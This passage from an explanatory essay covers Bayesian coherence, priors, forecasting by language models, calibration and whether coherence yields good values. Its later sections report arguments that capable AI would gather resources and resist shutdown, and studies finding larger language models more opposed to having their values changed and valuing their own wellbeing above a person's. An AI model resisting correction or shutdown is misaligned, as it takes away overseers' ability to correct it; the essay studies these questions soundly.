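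The accuracy argument doesn't support trusting a forecaster just because their credences are coherent. Suppose one forecaster gives a statement a credence of 0.01 and its negation 0.99, while a second gives them 0.9 and 0.2. The first forecaster is coherent and the second isn't, but the first is more accurate only if the statement is false. The argument guarantees only that some coherent pair, such as 0.85 and 0.15, is more accurate than the second forecaster's pair whether the statement is true or false.

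In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) point out that someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% sure that it does, is coherent. Someone who is 99.9% sure that it does and 1% sure that it doesn't is incoherent, but much closer to the evidence. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a belief like the first. By one estimate, its failure to provide timely drug treatment led to about 330,000 deaths.

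Coherent people may judge well once they have enough evidence, depending on their priors and on the hypotheses they consider.

### The problem of the priors

In philosophy, the problem of the priors is the question of what should constrain priors beyond the axioms. Subjective Bayesians answer that nothing has to, while objective Bayesians have often relied on the principle of indifference, which spreads credence evenly over the possibilities. This works for a die, which has six obvious possibilities, but it can give conflicting probabilities when there are several natural ways to divide up the possibilities.

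Van Fraassen used the example of a factory that makes cubes of unknown size. Suppose the sides can be anything up to 1 metre. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre?

| Credence spread evenly over | What "at most half a metre" becomes | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a side, 0 to 1 m | At most 0.5 m | 50% |
| Area of a face, 0 to 1 m² | At most 0.25 m² | 25% |
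| Volume, 0 to 1 m³ | At most 0.125 m³ | 12.5% |

All three rows describe the same cubes, so a person who applied the principle in every row would be incoherent.

Some objective Bayesians reply that the prior should be the same however we describe the problem. Spreading credence evenly over the logarithm of the cube's side length achieves this. If the sides range from 0.1 to 1 metre, the probability that a side is shorter than 0.5 metres is 70% whether we work with length, area or volume. But this method needs a smallest possible size, and the answer depends on it. With a minimum of 0.01 metres, the probability is 85%.

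The choice of prior can determine whether a person learns from experience. Someone who considers every sequence of coin flips equally likely will still give heads a probability of 50% after nine heads in a row, because the sequences that continue with heads and with tails had the same prior probability. Someone who considers every bias of the coin equally likely will give heads a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. Both started by spreading their credence evenly. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected the first prior because it makes learning impossible. That is a good reason, but it doesn't follow from the axioms.

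A puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955 makes the same difficulty harder to avoid. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both predicted all these observations with certainty, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A person who starts with equal credence in the two hypotheses will still have equal credence after a million emeralds, although the hypotheses make different predictions about emeralds first examined in 2100.

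Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language used to describe them. Suppose a language has the words "grue", meaning green if examined before 2100 and blue otherwise, and "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Its speakers would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise", which sounds as contrived to them as "grue" does to us. Solomonoff's universal prior makes simplicity precise as the length of a computer program, but the length depends on the computer, and a prior based on one with "grue" built in would give a higher probability to emeralds being grue. A preference for green therefore needs some support from outside probability theory, such as a view about which properties are natural.

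### Whether evidence corrects a bad prior

Bayesians often reply that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose one person has a credence of 1% in a hypothesis and another has 50%. Both then read four independent studies, each of which favours the hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of 10. Their credences end up at 99.0% and 99.99%.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Suppose Ann and Ben condition on the same growing body of evidence, and Ann gives positive probability to every event that Ben does. Ben must then be certain that their predictions about all future evidence will become arbitrarily close. If Ben also gives positive probability to every event that Ann does, Ann must be certain of this too.

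Two people can both give some probability to every finite sequence of coin flips and still fail to meet the condition. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin is fair, while Ben thinks every bias equally likely. Ben gives a probability of 1 to the long-run frequency of heads differing from one half, and Ann gives that a probability of 0. Ann will keep predicting a 50% chance of heads however many heads she sees.

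The theorem also puts no limit on how long convergence takes. In the example of the four studies, the gap between the two people starts at 49 percentage points and is still 49 points after two studies, when one person has reached 50% and the other 99%. A doctor or a government may have to act at that stage.

The theorem also covers only predictions of what people will observe. Someone who thinks researchers are faking the evidence about HIV may, like the believer in a cheese Moon, expect the same results from future studies as everyone else, and so never change their mind. The green and grue hypotheses also predict the same observations until 2100.

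Joseph Doob published a theorem in 1949 showing that, under fairly mild conditions, a Bayesian is certain in advance that their posterior will concentrate on the true hypothesis. There can be exceptions, but the Bayesian's own prior gives them a total probability of zero, so the theorem is reassuring only to someone who already trusts that prior.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that the exceptions can arise in fairly natural problems. Suppose we measure a quantity many times, and know that the errors are symmetric around zero but not what shape their distribution has. We then need a prior over both the quantity and every possible shape. Diaconis and Freedman found that, with one standard kind of prior, the posterior concentrates on wrong values of the quantity for some error distributions, however many measurements we take. This happens even though the prior doesn't rule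 out the truth or anything close to it. Freedman had shown in 1963 that it cannot happen when there are finitely many possible outcomes, so the problem comes from having infinitely many unknowns.

A more common failure is to leave the truth out of the list of hypotheses. Suppose a person considers only two possible biases for a coin, 0.3 and 0.8, and thinks them equally likely. The coin is actually fair. After 50 heads in 100 flips, the odds are

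(0.3 × 0.7)⁵⁰ / (0.8 × 0.2)⁵⁰ = (0.21 / 0.16)⁵⁰ ≈ 800,000

in favour of 0.3. The person has followed Bayes' rule perfectly and is almost certain of something false. In general, the posterior moves towards the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which is 0.087 nats per flip for a bias of 0.3 and 0.223 for 0.8. More flips only make the person more certain.

They could discover the mistake by testing the winning hypothesis on its own. A coin with a bias of 0.3 would land heads 50 or more times in 100 flips only about once in 45,000 tries. This should make them suspect that something is missing, but Bayes' rule has no step for adding a hypothesis that nobody has thought of. Adding "something else" to the list helps only a little, because nobody can calculate how likely the evidence would be if it were true.

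The statistician Leonard Savage gave one of the best-known axiomatic defences of Bayesian decision-making in 1954, but he restricted the theory to "small worlds", in which a person knows all the possible states of the world and their consequences (Gigerenzer, 2019, *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*). Most questions about politics, medicine or business, unlike casino games, are not small worlds.

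### What incoherence costs people

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished coherence from correspondence, which is how well judgements match the world. Arkes and colleagues think that psychologists should judge people by correspondence, using measures such as accuracy, health and wealth. They also searched the literature for evidence that incoherent people are worse off:

- They found 107 articles on people whose preferences go round in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. None showed anyone losing money again and again as a result.
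- They found 1,036 articles on people who prefer one lottery but put a higher price on another. Only four tested whether this costs people anything. In one of them, a third of choices showed the inconsistency at first, but fewer than 5% did after nine rounds in which the experimenters exploited it.
- They asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The replies mentioned ten studies, and only one seemed worth a closer look.

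Arkes and colleagues accept that the lack of evidence that incoherence harms people doesn't show it is harmless, since hardly anyone had looked. The four experiments arguably count against their view, because they suggest that people lose money when someone exploits their inconsistency, and then learn to avoid it. In addition, most of the articles are about preferences, so they show little about whether incoherent credences are harmful.

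In Tversky and Kahneman's dice game, an incoherent judgement led directly to a worse choice, without a bookie to exploit it. Most students preferred the longer sequence, which has an 8.1% chance of turning up in 20 rolls, to the shorter one, which has a 12.5% chance. With a prize of $25, the mistake cost each of those students about $1.10 on average.

The most relevant study for everyday beliefs may be one on prostate cancer screening. In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, for the base rate of the disease, the accuracy of the PSA blood test and the chance of cancer after a positive result. They then checked whether each person's answers were consistent with each other under Bayes' rule, and whether they agreed with the medical evidence. According to Arkes and colleagues, the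 correlation between consistency and accuracy was exactly zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

The result makes sense, because someone who knows Bayes' rule but nothing about prostate cancer can give consistent answers that are all wrong. Berg and colleagues quote Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 remark that, for probabilities to be rational, "internal consistency is not enough". With a sample of only 125, though, the result is also compatible with a weak correlation, up to about 0.18 in either direction.

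### Coherence as a sign of knowledge

Even if coherence doesn't make people accurate, it might help to identify the people who are. In Karvetski and colleagues' *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), 58 students answered questions on 60 topics. For each topic they gave the probability of four statements, such as these:

- Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon.
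- Neil Armstrong was not the first man on the Moon.
- Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the Moon.
- Either Armstrong or Aldrin was the first man on the Moon.

The probabilities for Armstrong and for Aldrin should add up to the probability for "either". The researchers adjusted each student's answers to the nearest coherent set and gave less weight to students whose answers needed larger adjustments.

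Suppose one student gives 95% to Armstrong, 5% to Aldrin and 100% to "either", while another gives 50%, 60% and 70%. The first student's answers are already coherent. Making the second student's answers coherent moves them a distance of 0.23 and lowers Armstrong to 37%. A simple average of the two adjusted answers for Armstrong is 66%. One way to weight the students is by e^(−10 × distance), which gives the second about a tenth of the first's weight and raises the average to 90%.

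Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed these data in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* by drawing many simulated groups from the students. In the best case, weighting by coherence reduced the average error by 21.4% compared with giving everyone equal weight. They had already adjusted the answers to be coherent before making this comparison, so the gain was in addition to any from the adjustment itself.

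The method worked better when related questions were far apart. Students who saw the four statements about the Moon together could make their numbers add up without knowing anything about Armstrong. Students who answered questions on every other topic in between probably couldn't remember their earlier numbers, but those who knew the answer were still coherent because true answers are always consistent with each other.

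The method can also favour the wrong people. Someone who is certain that Aldrin was first will be perfectly coherent, and a strong weighting will then make the group's answer much worse. Collins and colleagues also tried weighting each student by their coherence on the other 59 topics. This helped only a little when the related questions were far apart, and hardly at all when they were together. So coherence about the Moon landing seems to show knowledge of the Moon landing rather than good judgement in general.

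Coherence is more directly related to accuracy in problems that supply all the statistics, since the right answer then follows from Bayes' rule. In a 2018 study, David Mandel, Chris Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave intelligence analysts a problem of this kind. Some used a method that intelligence agencies recommend for comparing hypotheses, but it did not make them more accurate. Adjusting the analysts' answers to make them coherent and then combining them reduced the average error by 61%. Some of that gain came from combining the answers, which usually helps whether or not they are coherent.

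### Language models against expert forecasters

Forecasting tournaments measure correspondence directly, by comparing forecasts with what happens. The strongest human competitors are superforecasters, a name that originally meant the most accurate 2% of people in a large geopolitical tournament. Collins and colleagues cite evidence that superforecasters are also more coherent than other forecasters.

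The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its "market" questions come from prediction sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and are often about one-off events. Its "dataset" questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Nobody knows the answers when the systems make their forecasts, so the systems can't have memorised them.

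An earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that the best language model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. These scores count only the error on the event itself. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In preliminary results for dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

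These systems are more than single language models. Cassi's program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. Some of its accuracy therefore comes from better evidence and from averaging.

One weakness of the comparison is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline is not updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute lists the same problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

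Another problem is that entrants can see the current market price for each market question. In a pseudonymous forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than that price. None had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of comparisons, and neither had the superforecasters' median. A system could therefore score very well on these questions by copying the price.

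A tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having people and AI systems compete in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals in the 2026 tournament finished above every AI system.

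The best AI systems now forecast about as well as human experts on ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes where this may not hold. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions around late 2025, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. One event happening after a 5% forecast shows little, but a long run of errors in the same direction suggests that the forecasters' models of the subject are missing something.

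### Calibration before and after post-training

The log-loss argument gives a reason to expect good calibration from a language model trained only to predict text, but it no longer applies after post-training, the further training that turns the model into a chatbot.

The early evidence fitted this well. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The average gap rose from 0.007, which is almost perfect, before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. Researchers at Anthropic had seen similar damage in 2022, but repaired most of it with a single adjustment that made all of a model's next-word probabilities less extreme. This suggests that post-training had distorted the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the probabilities several chatbots stated in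 words were often better calibrated than their next-word probabilities.

The damage is easy to explain if the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, because a model with a 55% chance of being right then gains nothing by stating 55% confidence rather than 100%. If the reward also subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, the average penalty is 0.45 for stating 100% and 0.2475 for stating 55%, which is the lowest possible. Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models with a reward of this kind in 2025. They found that ordinary rewards for correct answers made calibration worse, and that the new reward improved it without making the answers less accurate.

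Researchers sometimes estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Illusions of Confidence?* that this can be misleading, because a model can give the same answer every time without strong evidence for it. They took 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the prompt, such as other AI systems agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

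### A check that needs no answer key

Brier scores and calibration can't be used to assess a forecast for 2040 until 2040. Coherence can be useful sooner, because a forecaster who gives two rival candidates a 70% and a 50% chance of winning an election has made a mistake, whoever wins.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether inconsistency predicts inaccuracy. They asked models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, about events that took place after the models' training data ended. From each question they generated related ones, such as its negation or its combination with another question, and asked each separately. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers, and compared it with the models' Brier scores.

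The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score for six of the ten checks. A high correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster could pass the check by answering 50% to everything.

| Check | Prediction-market questions | News questions | Passed by always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
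| Same answer when reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Rule of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

On the news questions, the three checks that a forecaster would fail by always answering 50% had the strongest correlations of the ten. This may be because passing them requires some idea of how two events are related, whereas a forecaster can pass the others by being vague.

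Much of the correlation may arise because better models are better at everything. Paleka and colleagues examined this by correlating the Brier scores with the models' errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Those correlations were lower, at 0.55 for the prediction-market questions and 0.38 for the news questions, so consistency seems to provide some extra information. But they tested only a limited selection of forecasters, and the swing from 0.60 to −0.36 for the simplest check shows how unstable such figures can be. Potash found a similar relationship within each of the newer models.

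Paleka's team then tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by making them more consistent. Their program asked the model several related questions and adjusted its answers until they agreed. The forecasts became more consistent under the rules the program used, but they did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent under other rules. The team warns that a model trained to pass consistency checks might learn to pass them without forecasting better. The checks are therefore probably more useful for finding bad forecasts than for training models.

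Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that will resolve by 2028, so that people can compare forecasters before the answers are known. A failed check doesn't show how to correct the forecast, though. For the two election candidates at 70% and 50%, the nearest coherent credences are 60% and 40%. But 80% and 20% may be much better if the polls strongly favour the first candidate, and judging that requires knowing how often similar polls have been wrong. If a third candidate could still enter the race, two credences that sum to 100% leave out that possibility but still pass the check.

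## Whether coherence makes for good values

A person can have coherent, accurate credences and use them to do harm, because decisions depend on what the person wants as well as what they think is likely. Preferences can also be coherent, which means roughly that they aren't circular and are consistent from one choice to the next. Some philosophers think that this kind of rationality, or a richer kind, pushes people towards good values. Some AI researchers have drawn the more worrying conclusion that capable machines will pursue a goal single-mindedly, whether it is good or bad.

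### Belief and preference in Savage's theory

In Savage's theory, a person chooses between acts without knowing which state the world is in, and the act and the state together determine the outcome. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts obey certain axioms chooses as if they had a credence in each state and a utility function, and always picked the act with the highest expected utility:

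expected utility of an act = sum over states of P(state) × utility of the act's outcome in that state

The axioms allow the same credences to be combined with any utility function. Suppose a doctor and a patient's heir both think the patient has a 90% chance of recovering with drug X and a 20% chance with drug Y. The doctor assigns a utility of 1 to recovery and 0 to death. The heir, who wants the inheritance, assigns them the other way round.

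| Drug | Credence in recovery | Expected utility for the doctor | Expected utility for the heir |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The doctor chooses X and the heir chooses Y. If a new trial lowers the chance of recovery with X to 10%, both will condition on it correctly and switch drugs. Evidence about the drugs can't make them agree unless it shows that the drugs are equally effective.

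Credences are harder to separate from utilities when we can see only a person's choices. Someone who thinks 25 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains may have a credence of 0.25 in rain. Or they may have a credence of 0.5 and find a dollar only a third as useful on a wet day as on a dry one. Savage excluded the second possibility by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

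### Hume's claim and the orthogonality thesis

The Scottish philosopher David Hume would not have accused the heir of bad reasoning. In 1739 Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief can't make anyone act unless they also have a desire.
2. Reasoning can change people's beliefs, including beliefs about how to get what they want, but it can't create a basic desire.
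3. So two people can reason equally well and have opposite aims.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a similar claim about machines, called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end:

1. An intelligent agent searches for the plan that best serves its goal.
2. The same kind of search can serve any goal.
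3. So nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal.

Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent machine could have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't imply that bad goals are likely or that good ones are easy to build in.

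*Arguing orthogonality published form* compares the orthogonality thesis to Hume's, but Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right. Even if some moral beliefs can motivate people without any desire, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or be very intelligent without ever forming them. The agent might also have nothing like human beliefs and desires.

### Reason as a limit on goals

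Immanuel Kant thought that reason limits what people may aim at. He held that rational people must be able to will that everyone act on the same principle they do. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises and the plan would not work. Modern Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard argue that anyone who values anything must, to be consistent, value the humanity of other people.

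Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, can instead argue that a good enough reasoner might discover them, just as it discovers mathematical facts. If recognising a moral fact is enough to motivate someone, a sufficiently intelligent heir would stop wanting the patient to die. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that, if moral truths motivate in this way, many of the combinations that Bostrom allows are impossible.

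Bostrom's answer to the realists uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position, but points out that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning. An agent could likewise lack whatever ability reveals moral facts and still plan better than everyone else.

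This answer also works against Kantians. The heir may well fail Kant's test, but an agent can satisfy both the probability axioms and Savage's axioms without passing it. Bostrom would be wrong if nobody could become very good at planning without also gaining moral motivation. That seems unlikely, because a successful swindler has to understand what promises mean to other people, and this understanding doesn't make the swindler more honest. A realist could say that the swindler doesn't fully understand promises, but the swindler would be just as dangerous.

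Coherence among moral views has a recognised role in ethics. John Rawls described reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Someone who thinks that pain is equally bad whoever feels it, but is indifferent to the pain of farm animals, has to change one of these views. This can improve people's values by exposing exceptions that they can't justify. But they may give up the principle instead of the exception, and people who start with different judgements may reach different views, much as coherent people with different priors may have different posteriors. Reflective equilibrium also demands much more than Savage's axioms, which allow a utility function that counts only the lives of people born on odd-numbered days.

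*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) gives a practical reason to want AI systems to have coherent values. An agent is hard to trust if we can't use its choice in one situation to predict its choice in a similar one. The paper also treats reasonable values as a separate requirement, since a consistently cruel agent would be predictable but not safe.

### Money pumps

An agent whose preferences go round in a circle can lose money. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The diner starts with a slice of mushroom pizza:

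| Trade | Why the diner accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom slice and 1 cent for a pineapple slice | Prefers pineapple to mushrooms | 1 cent |
| Pineapple slice for an onion slice | Prefers onions to pineapple | 1 cent |
| Onion slice for a mushroom slice | Prefers mushrooms to onions | 1 cent |

The diner ends up with a mushroom slice again and is a cent poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. It resembles a Dutch book, but it exploits preferences instead of credences. An agent can also lose money without anyone exploiting it. In an example Yudkowsky repeats from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will spend a lot on taxis.

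Any consistent ranking of the toppings would prevent the loss. There are six such rankings without ties, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one over another. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a hospital administrator with a fixed budget. Suppose the administrator pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child, but turns down dialysis machines that cost $100,000 and save three people each. Moving the money would save more lives, so an administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible has to put a roughly consistent price on a life. But an administrator who thinks one child is worth five grandparents can be just as consistent.

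In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses between gambles as if it were maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
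- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Philosophers have devised money pumps for agents that break each of these. Omohundro and Yudkowsky used arguments of this kind to make a prediction about AI:

1. An agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility can be led to give up things it values for nothing.
2. A capable agent will avoid such losses.
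3. So a capable agent will act as if it maximises a utility function.

Many people working on AI safety then inferred that such an agent would gather resources and resist being switched off, since it could achieve nearly any goal more easily if it had more resources and kept running.

### Whether capable agents must have goals

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a utility function that gives 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to every other possible history, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. The diner who makes three swaps and loses a cent likewise maximises a utility function that ranks that evening above all others. The fact that an agent maximises some utility function therefore doesn't imply that it will gather resources or resist being switched off. AI Impacts' *What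 do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this point. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also accepts the logic, but argues that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence arguments still show a pressure towards having goals, even if they don't prove that every capable agent will have them. Another reply is that training excludes utility functions like the robot's. Developers usually reward an AI system for results, such as code that passes its tests, so a system that went round in circles would score badly. This is a good reason to expect such systems to have goals, but it relies on facts about training and not on coherence alone.

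In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the claim that agents who don't maximise expected utility are open to avoidable losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. Money-pump arguments supply that connection, but they rely on extra assumptions, which Thornley thinks are especially doubtful in the arguments for completeness.

An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. We can tell this apart from indifference by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two equal piles of dollar bills will choose whichever pile we add a dollar to. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if we add a dollar to the egg.

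Their preferences could lead them to lose money, but Thornley points out that they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Suppose they have the egg and a dollar. They might swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up a dollar poorer. Under Thornley's rule they keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar they gave up. They don't prefer the egg to the album, so keeping the album doesn't go against their preferences either. They avoid the loss even though they still can't be described as maximising expected utility.

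Johan Gustafsson, who defended money-pump arguments in a 2022 book, replied that a rational choice should depend only on the options that remain. Once the person has the album, the egg with the dollar is no longer on offer, so having turned it down earlier is no reason to refuse the egg alone. Thornley answered that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, while the prediction about AI concerns what capable machines will do. This answer seems right, because a machine that followed the rule would avoid the loss whether or not following it was rational.

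Another reply is that such a machine may come to look as if it had complete preferences, because each choice it makes limits its later ones. Even then, its apparent preferences would depend on the order of the offers. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to design useful agents that don't resist being switched off.

### The measured preferences of language models

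Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the choices of 23 language models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, changing the order of the options. Because the answers could vary, they treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

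P(the model picks x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. The largest had circular preferences, like the diner's, in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their own highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

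Some of the preferences were troubling. To compare different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a × ln(N) + b to the utility of N units of each. If two goods have the same a, and their values of b differ by a × ln(10), the model values one unit of the good with the higher b as much as ten of the other. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, although most were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion. These results therefore do not support the idea that values become good as they become coherent.

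Later studies question how coherent and stable these preferences are. Ajayi and colleagues tested whether they extend to slightly different cases. For example, someone who would rather have a drug that halves the pain of a disease than a new park should also prefer a drug that ends the pain to the same park. The team wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. They then counted how often a model's preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved:

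| Model | Reasoning mode off | Reasoning mode on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning mode made every model more coherent, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one. The test is strict, because a model fails if it picks one version 10 times out of 20 and the next better version only 9 times. Many of the failures behind the low scores may therefore be small.

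In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two contexts, and the exchange rates varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

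These shifts may partly reflect a model's prediction of what a Reddit user or a student would write. The study didn't try to separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) suggests thinking of a model as a varied population instead of a single person. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that found large differences between models' stated preferences and those their choices reveal. The evidence supports broad rankings, such as saving a life over receiving money, much better than exact figures, such as ten American lives for one Japanese life.

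### Base rates and fairness

The doctor and the heir disagree about what to aim for, but a credence itself can also seem unfair. Suppose a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Men make up a larger share of doctors than of nurses, so a Bayesian might start with a credence of 70% that the man is the doctor. Suppose 30% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery. If we learn that the man has performed surgery, the odds that he is the doctor are 0.7 × 0.30 to 0.3 × 0.01, or a probability of 98.6%. If we learn instead that the woman has performed surgery, the probability that she is the doctor is only 92.8%.

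Ignoring gender would make these credences less accurate on average, if the figures are right. But the errors from using gender fall mainly on women who are doctors, who face the same error repeatedly because everyone uses the same base rate. The base rate may also result from past discrimination, and acting on it can help preserve it.

Some unfair judgements are statistical errors. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) warns against reversing a conditional probability, for example by inferring that someone who accepts a statement belongs to a group because many members of that group accept it. This inference ignores how small the group may be, which is the same mistake as in the cab problem.

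When the statistics are sound, it helps to separate credences from utilities. Suppose a receptionist needs to know which of two people, a man and a woman, is the doctor, and has a 70% credence that it is the man. If guessing wrong has a utility of −10, because it insults the woman and wastes time, then guessing that the man is the doctor has an expected utility of −3. If asking has a utility of −1, the receptionist should ask. The receptionist's credence can then follow the base rate without the receptionist treating anyone according to it. This doesn't satisfy some philosophers, such as Rima Basu, who think that a belief can itself wrong a person.

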